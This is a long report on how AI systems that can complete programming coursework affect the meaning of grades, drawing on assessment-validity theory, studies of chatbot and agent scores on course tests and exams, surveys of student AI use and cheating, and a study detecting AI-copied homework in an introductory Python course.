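# Grades, cheating and assessment in coding courses when AI can do the coursework

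## What a grade in a coding course is meant to show

Universities teach programming mostly through practice. Students in a first course write a small program nearly every week, usually at home, and hand it in for a mark. At the end of term the teacher combines those marks with quiz and exam results into a single grade. Generative AI systems, which produce text or code from a written request, can now write such programs, often well enough for full marks. This makes it harder to know what a good grade shows about a student.

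Computing departments call the first two programming courses CS1 and CS2. *Toward Predicting Success and Failure in CS2* (2020) reports that students at the University of North Carolina Wilmington need a C or better in CS1 to enter CS2, which moves on to data structures such as trees and hash tables and to the analysis of how an algorithm's running time grows. The CS2 teacher may never have seen the student write code, and neither has the employer who reads the transcript three years later. Both treat the grade as a credential, meaning evidence of skill that they accept without checking it themselves.

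### From weekly programs to a grade

If the week's task is to write a function that finds the second-largest number in a list, the student uploads the code and an autograder, a program that marks other programs, runs it on lists for which the teacher knows the answers, such as an ordinary list, one with repeated numbers and an empty one. The mark is typically the share of these tests that the function passes. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (2023), a systematic review, found that most such tools check correctness, either by running tests like these or by comparing the submission with known solutions. Few assess whether the code is readable or maintainable. Most return a result almost at once and accept repeated submissions, so a student who fails a test can fix the program and try again.

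Letting students resubmit work to an autograder is a good way to teach, but the resulting grade is limited as evidence of what a student can do. The autograder checks only the finished file, so its result is the same whether the student, someone else or an AI wrote it. This mattered less ten years ago. Now a student who pastes the failed test into a chatbot benefits from resubmitting just as much as one who works out the error.

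How much of this the final grade reflects depends on how each part of the course is weighted. In the University of Pennsylvania's CS1, according to *Comparison of Three Programming Error Measures for Explaining Variability in CS1 Grades* (2024), eight homework programs made up 60% of the grade, two timed exams 22%, and attendance, code reviews and online quizzes the remaining 18%. The part-online course in *Evaluation Process for an Introductory Programming Course Using Blended Learning* (2017) gave exams more weight. The first in-person exam alone counted for 35%, while weekly work and a group project counted for 10% each. The teachers' reasons still apply. They did not want to pass students who had made an effort all term but failed the exams, and they could not tell whether every member of a project group could reproduce the group's work.

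In other courses, students do more of the work where staff can see it. *Assessing Engineering Student Perceptions of Introductory CS Courses in an Indian Context* (2025) describes a first-year course with weekly three-hour labs and lab exams that include an oral exam (viva). Practice varies enough that *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) used ten categories to record the weights in syllabuses, including one for exams that a syllabus does not identify as open or closed.

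The most important distinction for this report is between unsupervised work, which students do without anyone seeing how they produce it, and supervised exams, which they take under observation and with controlled access to tools.

### The chain from code to conclusion

Assessment validity is the extent to which the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a mark. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning of scores, not of the test itself. On this account, the conclusion that a student who scored 90 on a homework sheet can write a loop may be valid or invalid, but the sheet itself is neither.

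Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed checking such a conclusion by writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the decision, listing what each step assumes, and looking hardest at the doubtful assumptions. Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide who may take calculus and who must first take a remedial course. For this to make sense, calculus has to require algebra. The test has to measure the right algebra, reliably and without large systematic errors, and the cutoff has to separate students who are ready from students who aren't. People rarely write down some of the other assumptions, such as that the remedial course works. Wilmington's C rule has the same structure, with CS1 in place of the algebra test.

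Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for teachers in the health professions, set out Kane's approach as four inferences. For a homework program they look like this:

| Inference | Conclusion | Main assumption | If an AI system wrote the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark reflects the quality of the program | The tests cover what a good program must do | Still holds |
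| Generalisation | The student can solve similar tasks | The student's own skill produced the program | Breaks |
| Extrapolation | The student can cope with CS2 or a programming job | Course tasks draw on the same skills as later work | Has no established skill to build on |
| Decision | The student should enter CS2 or get the job | The threshold is in the right place | Carries the error forward |

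So the failure comes at the second step. The program passes the autograder's tests, and 100 is the correct mark for it, but that mark no longer reflects anything the student did. The later steps depend on the mark being for the student's own work.

Kane expected most faults in this kind of reasoning to be in its assumptions, and thought hidden assumptions were especially troublesome. For a long time, one hidden assumption was that the student wrote the homework. This was never entirely safe, but students who wanted to cheat had to find a friend who would let them copy or pay a stranger to do the work.

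A construct is the skill or knowledge that examiners want to measure. Messick uses the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for anything that lets some people score well without that skill or knowledge, such as a clue in the wording of a question or a reading passage that some candidates already know. It makes their scores invalidly high, and a chatbot that does the whole assignment is an extreme case.

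A student who submits AI-written code may be a strong programmer who was short of time and could have earned the same mark alone. But the mark no longer distinguishes that student from a classmate who cannot write a loop.

### Integrity and validity come apart

Academic integrity means following the rules on whose work students may submit and what help they may use. People easily confuse it with validity because the most familiar kind of cheating damages both. If a student submits AI-written homework in a course that bans AI and nobody notices, the student has broken a rule and the mark is poor evidence of skill.

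Now let the course permit AI without limit. The student does exactly the same thing and breaks no rule, yet the mark is just as poor as evidence of what the student can do alone. This is hardly an exotic case. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, examined 55 policy documents from universities, sector bodies and publishers. By default 24 of them permitted AI use within limits, and only 4 prohibited it. (Ansari's sample leans towards the United Kingdom and includes about ten policies written for authors, so these figures are no census of universities.)

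Sometimes a student also breaks the rules without changing what their mark means. For example, one student uses AI exactly as the course allows but never files the required declaration. Another discusses the problem with a classmate, against the rules, and then writes the program unaided.

Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* that universities have been focusing on cheating when they should be focusing on validity. Part of their case is that cheating is poorly defined. Universities usually define it by a list of forbidden acts, and scholars disagree about what belongs on the list. If the list is broad enough, researchers can report that more than 90% of students cheat.

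Dawson and colleagues devote most of their case to why cheating is bad. They argue that it damages validity, because the university certifies abilities that it has not seen. They reject two other reasons. The first, a common one, is that cheating gives the cheat an unfair advantage. Drawing on the philosopher Mathieu Bouville, they reply that this treats education as a race. Where grades record whether each student has met a fixed standard, one student's undeserved A does not lower anyone else's mark. The second is that cheating harms the cheat's own learning, but so can a part-time job, and universities do not punish students for having one. An exam that a disabled student cannot take properly also damages validity, because it produces a misleading mark, and some measures against cheating make this kind of problem worse.

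Giving no credit for work that a student did not do is therefore ordinary assessment and doesn't require judging the student's character. Teachers should not set rules that students will probably break, because teachers will then interpret the marks as if everyone had obeyed. A high-stakes task is badly designed if it depends on students not using AI but there is no way to stop them.

I find no reason to

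 object to any of that, an honest student might answer, but I still spent my weekend on a program that my neighbour got from a chatbot in ten minutes. The complaint is about fairness and honesty, and better test design does not fully answer it. Makridis and Englander, whom Dawson and colleagues cite, hold that nobody has yet made a successful case for cheating being anything but morally wrong, and that the burden of proof lies with those who try. Dawson and colleagues themselves accept that cheats who graduate without the required skills devalue their classmates' degrees. They also restrict their proposal to systems that grade against fixed standards. Where a department ranks students for a limited number of places, the undeserved A does cost somebody something. Messick, for one, counted fairness among the social values that have force outside measurement.

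Honesty also matters to validity, because when nobody watches students work, inferring skill from a mark depends mostly on their honesty. Still, Dawson and colleagues have the better frame for the narrower question of what a grade shows, because marks can be uninformative even in a course where nobody cheats. Dawson later acknowledged that "cheating and all that matters", but maintained that assessing what was meant to be assessed matters more, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI: cheating matters but redrawing assessment 'matters most'*.

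### Programming alone or with any tool

Whether AI-written homework is good evidence for a grade depends on what the grade is meant to show. It is poor evidence that a student can program unaided. If the grade is meant to show that a student can produce working software with whatever tools are available, it is less obvious that the homework is poor evidence, because the student did produce working software.

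The best case for grading what students can do without AI starts with the later work that depends on it. Someone who can't follow a loop won't notice that an AI-generated tree algorithm fails on an empty tree. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, favours bringing AI into the curriculum but argues that it makes the fundamentals more important, because people rely on them to evaluate generated work. There is also an economic argument that employers can buy the AI system directly, so they need a grade to show what the student adds.

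Programmers, however, have always used tools, and nobody thinks less of them for using a compiler. Mahmoud expects graduates to increasingly supervise AI agents that edit several files, run tests and pursue a goal over many steps. An exam without such tools leaves out that skill, a fault that Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Messick also argues that heavy reading demands distort a test of subject knowledge but are relevant if the test is meant to predict performance in a role that requires reading. By the same reasoning, if programming jobs require skill with AI, the assessment should measure that skill. Using AI also helps beginners. The course in *CS1-LLM* (2024) let students use Copilot, an AI coding assistant, on projects so that they could attempt larger programs than a first course normally allows.

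This second case is a good one, but it does not justify grading programs written for weekly homework. If pasting the assignment into a chatbot earns full marks, everyone who does so gets the same mark, which reflects the chatbot's ability rather than theirs. A task that allows open use of tools measures the student only where the student's own decisions change the outcome. Mahmoud accordingly calls a finished program "an increasingly weak proxy for professional competence" and wants students to explain, verify, modify and account for what they submit.

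A course can reasonably assess students both with and without tools, provided that it keeps the two apart. Ansari points out that a secure task establishes unaided ability and an open task establishes the quality of work with tools, which are different claims about a student. The final exam in *CS1-LLM* had a separate part for each, with four coding tasks to do without Copilot and then one large problem to do with it. Each part was worth 15% of the exam, and the exam was worth 25% of the course, so each part made up 3.75% of the final grade. The single grade on the transcript combines both parts with everything else in the course.

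### What the weights can hide

Suppose homework counts for 40% of a course grade, a supervised exam counts for 60%, and the pass mark is 50%. A student who submits AI-written homework and scores 100% on it has 40 points, and needs only 10 of the exam's 60 to pass, which is a score of 16.7% on the exam. Guessing at random on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question would earn 25% on average.

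If homework makes up a fraction *w* of the course grade and the pass mark is 50, a student who scores 100 on the homework needs an exam mark of (50 − 100*w*) / (1 − *w*) to pass, or zero once *w* reaches one half.

| Weight of homework | Exam mark needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 28.6% |
| 40% | 16.7% |
| 50% or more | 0% |

If the pass mark is 50% and homework counts for at least half the grade, a student with full marks on the homework can leave the exam blank and still pass. Going by Pennsylvania's weights alone, a student would get 60 points out of 100 for perfect homework, and 78 for full marks on everything except the two exams. In the 2017 blended course, a student with perfect weekly work would have needed 44.4% on the rest to reach the same pass mark.

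A separate pass mark for the exam closes this route, but the weights also hide differences among students who pass. In the 40/60 course, a student who writes the homework unaided and scores 70 on both the homework and the exam gets a final mark of 70. A classmate who submits AI-written homework for 100 and scores 50 on the exam also gets 70. Both have passed the exam, and their transcripts are identical, although the first student scored 20 points higher on the exam, the only supervised part of the course.

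## How well AI systems score on coding-course assessments

The classmate in the 40/60 example scored 100 on AI-written homework. That score would have been optimistic in 2021, but by 2026 a free chatbot earned roughly that on a first-year Java test in Estonian, usually on its first attempt. There is good evidence for first-year courses but much less for upper-level courses and whole degrees.

### From Codex to GPT-4

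In an early test in September 2021, Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave real CS1 exam questions to Codex, an OpenAI model that turned written descriptions into code, and compared its marks with those of students who had taken the same exams. They published the results in 2022. Codex ranked in the top 25% of the students, according to *Generative AI in Computing Education*, an overview from University College Dublin.

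Passing a whole course takes more than answering short CS1 exam questions, though. Savelka, Agarwal and Bogart (2023), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?*, tested the models of the time on 599 exercises from three Python courses, ranging from multiple-choice questions to multi-file projects. The models scored below 70% even on entry-level modules.

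About three months later, *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) repeated the work with GPT-4 and got a different result. Two of the courses each have five multiple-choice tests, and students must score at least 70% on every one. GPT-4 passed all ten tests, whereas GPT-3.5 had passed four.

In the third course, projects typically make up about 80% of the grade, and an autograder marks them. GPT-4 earned 71.7% of the project points with its first submissions. The researchers then sent the autograder's comments back to the model and submitted the revised code, repeating this until the code had full marks or stopped changing. For example, when the autograder commented that a book's page count should be a whole number and not text, the next version of the code converted it. Resubmitting raised GPT-4's score to 83.4% and GPT-3.5's from 53.6% to 66.4%.

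GPT-4 did worst on the project about debugging, testing and packaging, scoring 42 out of 95 points after 34 resubmissions. Parts of that project involved moving files or typing commands, which a model that only returns text cannot do, so Savelka and colleagues did not attempt them. Another task came with a data file too long to fit in the prompt, and GPT-4 failed it until the researchers pasted in a few sample records. They thought that redesigning coding tasks around outside tools and material beyond the instructions was promising. They advised against writing multiple-choice tests to exploit GPT-4's weaknesses, because they expected those weaknesses to disappear soon.

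### The Tartu tests

The most detailed recent results come from the University of Tartu in Estonia. First-year students there take an introductory Python course, then a Java course on object-oriented programming, where programs consist of objects that combine data with the operations on it. Between 270 and 330 students enrol each year. For *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) gave five AI systems the course's tests and exam questions.

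The course has two programming tests, each worth 16 points, and a final exam worth 33. Together they make up nearly 64% of the grade. In each test, students have 105 minutes to write a complete program, such as one for renting out laptops and tablets, to a detailed specification. They can compile and run their code. The exam lasts an hour and consists mostly of short questions about pieces of code, which students may not compile or run.

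In a survey of students, 87.8% of respondents had used AI for the course at least once. Lepp and Kaimre picked the five systems that students named most often. Four were free versions, and the fifth was Microsoft's M365 Copilot, a paid product that Tartu students get through their university accounts. The researchers entered each task in Estonian, with default settings and no extra instructions. The course instructor marked only the first answer, using the same scheme as for students. Each system wrote programs for three versions of each test and answered ten exam questions per topic.

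A year earlier, Lepp and Kaimre gave the same tasks to ChatGPT and Copilot in *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?*

| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
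| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 |
| Students, average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 |
| Students, median | 15.70 | 14.75 | 27.33 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (2025 study) | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 |
| Copilot (2025 study) | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 |

Each of the two scores of 10.67 is due to one failed program. A compiler has to translate a Java program before it can run, and the course gives zero for any program that does not compile. Copilot's program had three single quotation marks in a row where Java does not allow them, and would otherwise have scored 15. Claude's program left out an import, a line that makes ready-made code available to the program, and would otherwise have had full marks. The other 28 programs scored at least 15.

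The same rule also lowers the students' averages, so the medians are a fairer comparison. On test 1 the median student scored 15.70, which is practically level with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The gap is clearer on test 2 and clearest in the exam, where ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all scored above the upper quartile of students. None of the systems reached the top tenth. (The exam starts with an integrity statement worth one point. Going by the marks for each topic, the chatbots' totals include it.)

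ChatGPT's exam score rose by more than 7 points between the two studies, but this reflects more than one year's progress, because the 2025 study used ChatGPT-3.5, which dates from ChatGPT's launch in 2022. That study also had no way to enter the exam's picture question, so each system lost 2 points. ChatGPT earned 1.4 points on that question in 2026. Its score on the rest of the exam rose by nearly 6 points, enough to move it from below the bottom quartile of students to above the top quartile.

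### What the chatbots got wrong

Some errors were about concepts that students also find hard. In Java, an interface is a list of methods for classes to provide. All five systems wrongly answered that an interface cannot contain a constant, and four wrongly answered that a class must implement an interface if the two share a method name. But an exam about interfaces would do little to keep AI from scoring well, since every system still averaged at least 1.5 points out of 2 on the two sets of questions about them.

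The chatbots had more trouble with exam questions that use pictures. Some show a window drawn by a Java program and ask which code produces it, and others show code and ask which window it produces. ChatGPT averaged 1.4 points out of 2 on these questions and Gemini averaged 0.8. The chatbots could often describe the correct picture but then failed to pick it out of the screenshot.

They also missed requirements that a task only implied. In all three versions of test 2, ChatGPT declared methods public although the description implied they should be private. Answers also often contained just one solution when an exam question asked for every valid one. Lepp and Kaimre found that the systems generally did better at writing whole programs than at answering short questions about concepts, which is a problem for courses that treat writing programs as the harder test.

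These results show what a student gets by pasting in a task and handing in whatever comes back. A student could do better with a little effort, for instance by sending the compiler's error message back to the chatbot. The study didn't allow retries or let the systems run their code, and it used mostly free versions of models that newer ones have since replaced. Each system tried each task only once, so two compilation failures in 30 programs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

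Lepp and Kaimre do not report hiding from the instructor which answers came from AI, and knowing this could have raised or lowered the marks. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), a study at ETH Zurich, hid the source by mixing two AI-generated submissions with 134 from students on a take-home exam. Hiding the source probably matters less when marking a Java program, where the Tartu scheme gives points for specified parts, than when marking a proof.

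### Agents that run and repair their own code

Both of the Tartu zeros came from errors that a compiler reports immediately. Given a Tartu test, a coding agent, which is an AI system that can use a computer's tools as well as produce text, would compile its program, read any error messages and correct the code until it compiled. Working this way, Claude would have needed one more round to fix the missing import that lost it 16 points. Once the program compiled, the agent would run it on sample data and fix whatever failed.

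The Python projects from 2023 already showed part of this effect, but with feedback from an autograder. Savelka and colleagues also cite a study by Piccolo and colleagues in which ChatGPT solved 75.5% of 184 exercises from a bioinformatics programming course at the first attempt and 97.3% with feedback.

Newer evidence comes from outside coding courses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested AI systems on an office-software exam. Codex, a name OpenAI has reused for its coding agent, scored 68.8%, 32.6 percentage points more than its underlying model scored with a single answer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gained 16.4 points and reached 53.0%. The agents could run their code, but they also had more tools and up to an hour per task, so the improvement cannot be attributed to running code alone. Both agents' code ran successfully 98–99% of the time, but they still lost marks on details such as exact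 style names and colour values.

An agent is less likely to notice an error that has no visible effect. The methods ChatGPT made public in the Tartu test compiled, and the program would run the same if they were not public. Homework can often help an agent find such errors, because a course that lets students resubmit to an autograder gives the agent the same hints it gives students.

Some teachers have tested AI agents on their own exams. Anand, in *If a bot passes your exam, what are you teaching?*, describes a remote exam for the course Tools in Data Science, which some students in 2023 had considered impossible. Codex solved one of its questions in about six minutes, for about 50 cents, and succeeded in all three attempts. Several students scored 10 out of 10 in 15 minutes on an exam meant to take 45, which Anand takes as a sign that they already use agents.

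Anand later wrote a ten-question workshop exam meant to resist AI. *Two Words, Ten Questions, and a Machine That Read the Source* (2026) reports that one Codex agent scored 10 and another scored 9, losing a point because of an invalid access token. Demonstrations this small cannot establish a success rate, but they show that making a remote exam harder, which Anand had also tried, may stop students working without AI and still not stop agents.

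### Upper-level courses, large projects and whole degrees

Some early studies found that AI scores fell as courses got more advanced. Lepp and Kaimre cite work by Richards and colleagues in which ChatGPT could pass undergraduate computing assessments but struggled with postgraduate ones. They also cite Malinka and colleagues, who found in 2023 that ChatGPT passed all four information security courses they tried, in Czech, but beat the student average in only one.

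In the largest of the earlier studies, *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. They put each question to GPT-4 in eight ways, such as asking directly or asking for the reasoning first. GPT-4 got 65.8% of the questions right when they took the most common result, and at least one of the eight answers was right for 85.1%. The second figure matters for a student who can recognise a correct answer without being able to produce it.

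The researchers then grouped the courses by degree and counted how many GPT-4 would pass.

| Pass mark | Computer science bachelor's courses passed | Computer science master's courses passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 100% |
| 60% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

So the master's courses were no safer than the bachelor's. Borges and colleagues attributed this to the types of question, because GPT-4 was good at code and text but poor at mathematical derivations, which were more common in the bachelor's courses in their data. Within a course, GPT-4 scored lower on harder questions, but students also tended to do badly on those.

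This evidence is not enough to answer yes to the question in the study's title. The researchers left out projects, labs and any question with a picture, and about 57% of the material they first collected did not qualify. Their sample covered between a third and two thirds of the required courses in each degree. They also pooled homework and exam questions without weighting them as each course does, and students often sit exams without access to AI.

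The marking is also a concern because GPT-4 graded the open answers, including its own. On a sample that humans also graded, its average grade was only 2.75% higher than theirs, but in one course the two differed by 26%. I therefore trust the overall results more than the pass or fail result for any single course.

*The Lazy Student's Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025) tested ChatGPT on a semester-long control systems course at the University of Illinois. The course is in engineering, not computing, but its 115 pieces of assessed work include Python programming as well as multiple-choice questions and long written analyses. The researchers imitated a student who makes as little effort as possible, and ChatGPT passed.

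Borges and colleagues recommended larger class projects, partly because they expected these to reduce the impact of AI. This was reasonable in 2024, when a model answered one question at a time, but agents have since weakened the case. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written by AI and built with a compiler that AI also wrote. Writing a small operating system or compiler is a traditional project in upper-level computing courses.

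The same paper lists other large systems that agents have built. The company Cursor ran hundreds of agents for about a week to produce a web browser of over a million lines. A developer named Stenström used an agent to build JustHTML, a program that interprets the code of web pages and passes the 9,200 tests in an existing suite. Stenström and *TinyMonOS* both conclude that a complete set of tests lets an agent measure its own progress. A good autograder provides such tests for a course project.

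None of these systems received a course grade, and few students could run hundreds of agents for a week. Course projects are also much smaller. A department that still relies on a project's size to prevent students from doing it with AI should probably test an agent on it first.

### Einstein and the whole online course

A student who uses a chatbot for an online course still has to log in, find the tasks and submit the answers. In February 2026 a start-up called Companion advertised Einstein, a product that would also do these steps if students gave it access to their accounts on Canvas, a platform where universities post course material and collect assignments. In *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas*, Landymore quotes the website's promise that Einstein would log in every day, watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework. The product was for online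 courses in general, not specifically programming courses.

The company withdrew the product within about a week, on 26 February. Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026) reports that the company had first toned down its marketing, replacing an offer to "knock out assignments" while students slept with one to prepare flashcards and study plans overnight.

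Einstein's founder, Advait Paliwal, told Times Higher Education that the tool shut down because of a cease-and-desist letter from CMG Worldwide, which manages the rights to Albert Einstein's name. According to a note to an Inside Higher Ed article, reproduced in the UCLA Faculty Association's *straws in wind part 272* (2026), Paliwal received such a letter from Instructure, the owner of Canvas. In both accounts a legal threat ended Einstein, and nothing suggests that Canvas had found a way to block the tool.

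Much less is known about whether Einstein worked. Landymore wrote that it was unclear whether the claims about it held up. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI bot that submits homework for students starts an arms race* quotes a computer scientist who wondered whether the product was real. Michelle Kassorla recorded a trial of it and found in under three minutes that it was a wrapper, a thin layer of software around an existing product. Downes quotes her alarm at having just installed an agent on a family computer.

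The existing product was OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own machines. In *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, Watkins dismisses Einstein as marketing hype and considers OpenClaw erratic and insecure. None of these accounts mentions a course Einstein completed or a mark it earned.

Other agents have done parts of what Einstein's website promised. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration by David Wiley in which an OpenAI agent signed in to Canvas, looked up its tasks, completed a quiz and wrote a brief answer to an assignment. Tim Mousel has shown an agent finding and completing the assignments that were due. According to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, the Modern Language Association had warned about such tools in October 2025, four months before Einstein appeared.

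These demonstrations cover separate tasks and do not follow an agent through a term to a final grade. The Illinois study did reach a final grade, but researchers played the student. Together, the results make it likely that an agent could complete an online programming course in which all the work is unsupervised, though none of them demonstrates this directly. Watkins doubts that many students will set up an agent like OpenClaw, and expects the more immediate threat to come from web browsers with a built-in agent, which take far less effort to use.

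## Student use of AI for coursework and its effect on learning

A chatbot that can earn full marks on homework distorts grades only if students hand in what it writes. Most programming students now use AI for coursework in some way. Far fewer admit to submitting its code against the rules, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many actually submit it. *Beyond the Benefits* (Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 224 papers on the harms of generative AI in computing education and found that worries about cheating often rested on speculation and argument, while claims about harm to students' thinking and learning more often had evidence behind them.

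### Students who say they use AI

The Java course at Tartu bans AI in tests but allows it for homework, so students have little reason to hide that use. In *Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026), Lepp reports that 87.1% of the 210 students who answered a survey there had used AI at least once. They asked for explanations and help finding errors more often than for code, with averages of 2.75, 2.74 and 2.03 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (every week).

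The last figure may well be too low. A third of the class did not respond, and those who did gave their names, because Lepp wanted to match their answers to their test marks. They had also heard in the first lecture that they should not rely too much on AI for homework.

A similar pattern appears in a CS1 course that allows AI. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports that almost all students used AI for at least part of each assignment, but only 27 of the 92 surveyed said it had written code for them. Keystroke records from the course contain more pasting than records from earlier semesters, which banned AI for coding assignments. Students can also paste text from other sources, so the records do not show whether the remaining 65 answered accurately.

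Surveys of students in all subjects report different rates of AI use partly because they ask different questions. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, cite a Gallup and Lumina survey in which 57% of US undergraduates used AI every week, and a British survey in which 88% used it to help with assessed work. The first figure counts only regular users, while the second includes anyone who used AI to explain a difficult reading, and neither measures how many students cheated.

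### Students who admit breaking the rules

The most direct evidence on coding courses comes from a small study. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) anonymously surveyed a class of about 120 in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. To make honesty easier, the survey asked how many times students had used AI to generate code when the teacher did not allow it, rather than whether they had. Of the 49 students with valid responses, 28% admitted doing so at least once.

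That is about 14 people. The rate for the whole class could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 71 students had ever done it, to 71%, if all of them had. The question also covered every programming course a student had taken, so someone who once generated a few lines counts the same as someone who generated a whole term's homework.

People tend to under-report misconduct even in anonymous surveys, so the true figure may be higher than 28%. But some students may have admitted to AI use that was not misconduct. The one student who admitted unauthorised use and agreed to an interview said they had not disclosed it "mostly because there was no policy". The figure also does not show that AI has made cheating more common. Delphino cites earlier estimates of 20% to 30% for traditional plagiarism in computing, and a 2003 survey by Sheard and colleagues in which almost 80% of about 500 computing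 undergraduates admitted some form of cheating.

Researchers also ask students about their classmates, which usually produces much higher figures. Between June and September 2026, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon surveyed undergraduates in all subjects, 1,201 at Dartmouth College and 1,003 at colleges across the United States. According to Dartmouth's summary (2026), few students admit to taking shortcuts with AI, but many suspect their classmates of it.

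In a representative sample, students' reports of their own misuse and of their peers' misuse cannot both be right on average, because every student is also a peer. Students may play down their own misuse, exaggerate other people's, or do both. Thirty classmates can also all report the same student who boasts about using ChatGPT. In Delphino's survey, however, more students admitted misuse (28%) than knew another student who had done it (22%), perhaps because students on an online degree see less of each other.

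Researchers have directly observed people using AI when asked not to, though these were paid programmers, not students. For the trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, described further below, Shen and Tamkin (2026) needed a group that worked without AI. In their first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway. They made the instructions more explicit for a second pilot, and about 25% still did. The researchers could see participants copying the instructions and pasting in code. They got a compliant group only after switching to another recruitment platform, where they could record screens. These participants had no grade at stake, so the percentages do not carry over to a course, but they do suggest that a warning achieves little when nobody is watching.

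### Pressure, opportunity and rationalisation

*Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI* (Chen, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) uses the fraud triangle, Donald Cressey's theory of financial fraud, to explain why students cheat. According to the theory, a person cheats only when three conditions hold at once: they feel pressure, they see an opportunity that looks easy or safe, and they can justify the act by their own morals.

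Computing students were under pressure to cheat before AI. In the 2003 survey, their top reasons for cheating were lack of time, fear of failing and a heavy workload. ChatGPT mainly changed the opportunity, because students can now get a program in seconds for free. Delphino's interviewee rationalised using ChatGPT by describing it as help with "the busy work of coding" rather than the part that takes real knowledge. Lepp's survey covered another common justification, that using AI against the rules is fine as long as students understand the code.

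If students react to each other, Chen and colleagues seem too optimistic in arguing that cheating will rise only modestly because AI directly affects only the opportunity to cheat. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that many students feel pressure to use AI on graded take-home work to keep up, and that a majority consider such work increasingly unfair. When a course ranks its students, an honest student falls behind once enough classmates submit AI-written code. Students can also excuse their own cheating by believing that everybody does it. Because students may overestimate how much their classmates cheat, this belief could lead to widespread cheating even if it was false at first.

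Unclear rules make it easier for students to rationalise cheating and can lead others to break the rules unintentionally. *Silent on Code?* (2026) examined the core AI guidance of 27 Canadian universities and polytechnics. Twelve mentioned code, mostly as one item in a list of things AI can produce. None named an AI coding assistant, explained how to credit generated code, or gave guidance on assessing programming. Individual departments and teachers may set their own rules, but then a student taking four courses may have four sets of rules to follow.

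Students also interpret the same rules differently. For *Did Alice Do Wrong?*, Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues (2025) gave 262 students in Toronto and 48 in South Korea eight short stories about Alice, a beginner who gets help from AI. In one story, she reads the AI's code, closes the window and writes her own. In another, she copies five lines into her function and edits them to fit. Both universities let instructors set the rules, and the surveyed courses had the same policy. Yet in nearly every story, the Toronto students were more likely to call Alice's conduct unethical and against the rules. The amount of AI code in her final submission influenced students' ethical judgments most.

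Harrington and colleagues attribute the difference to national culture. But the Canadians were non-specialists taking introductory programming, while the Koreans were taking data science courses, mostly in their third or fourth year. Year of study did not explain the difference, though the subject might. Whatever the cause, a teacher who tells students to "do your own work" leaves them to decide which of Alice's actions that covers.

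### The Illinois plagiarism study

Researchers can look for traces of copying in the code if they don't trust students' admissions. Chen and colleagues did this early, in an introductory Python course for non-technical majors at the University of Illinois. In spring 2023, shortly after ChatGPT became popular, staff noticed students finishing homework remarkably quickly. One student submitted a seven-line program 17 seconds after the question appeared. The course banned ChatGPT, and some of the students staff accused admitted pasting in its answers.

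Chen and colleagues compared that semester's 433 students with the 550 who had taken the course in autumn 2022 under the same instructor, which makes 983 in all. They first measured how far each correct answer differed from classmates' answers to the same question and read through the most unusual ones. From these they chose four markers that a script could find:

- advanced Python features that the course did not teach
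- comments, which the course neither required nor rewarded
- print statements in answers to questions that did not ask for printing
- code outside the function that the question asked for, usually a line to test it

For example, one question asked for a function that subtracts a given amount from every number in a list. The course taught students to loop through the list and build a new one. An answer that used a list comprehension, which does this in a single line, received the first marker.

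These markers don't prove that a particular student copied, since anyone can write a comment, so the researchers estimated how often the markers were wrong. Marked answers were about ten times as common in homework as in supervised exams, where students could not reach ChatGPT or answer sites, so the researchers concluded that about 10% of the marked homework answers were probably students' own work. They also collected answers to 23 homework questions from ChatGPT and from answer sites such as Chegg, and the markers missed about 15% of these.

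The 10% and 15% estimates are both rough. Students under time pressure in an exam may leave out comments that they would write at home, so more than 10% of the marked homework may have been honest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the script may miss more than 15% on other questions, because the 23 questions already attracted many marked answers. They call the 10% a false positive rate, but it is the share of marked answers that were honest. The actual false positive rate, which is the share of honest answers that were marked, must have been much smaller, because most homework answers had no marker.

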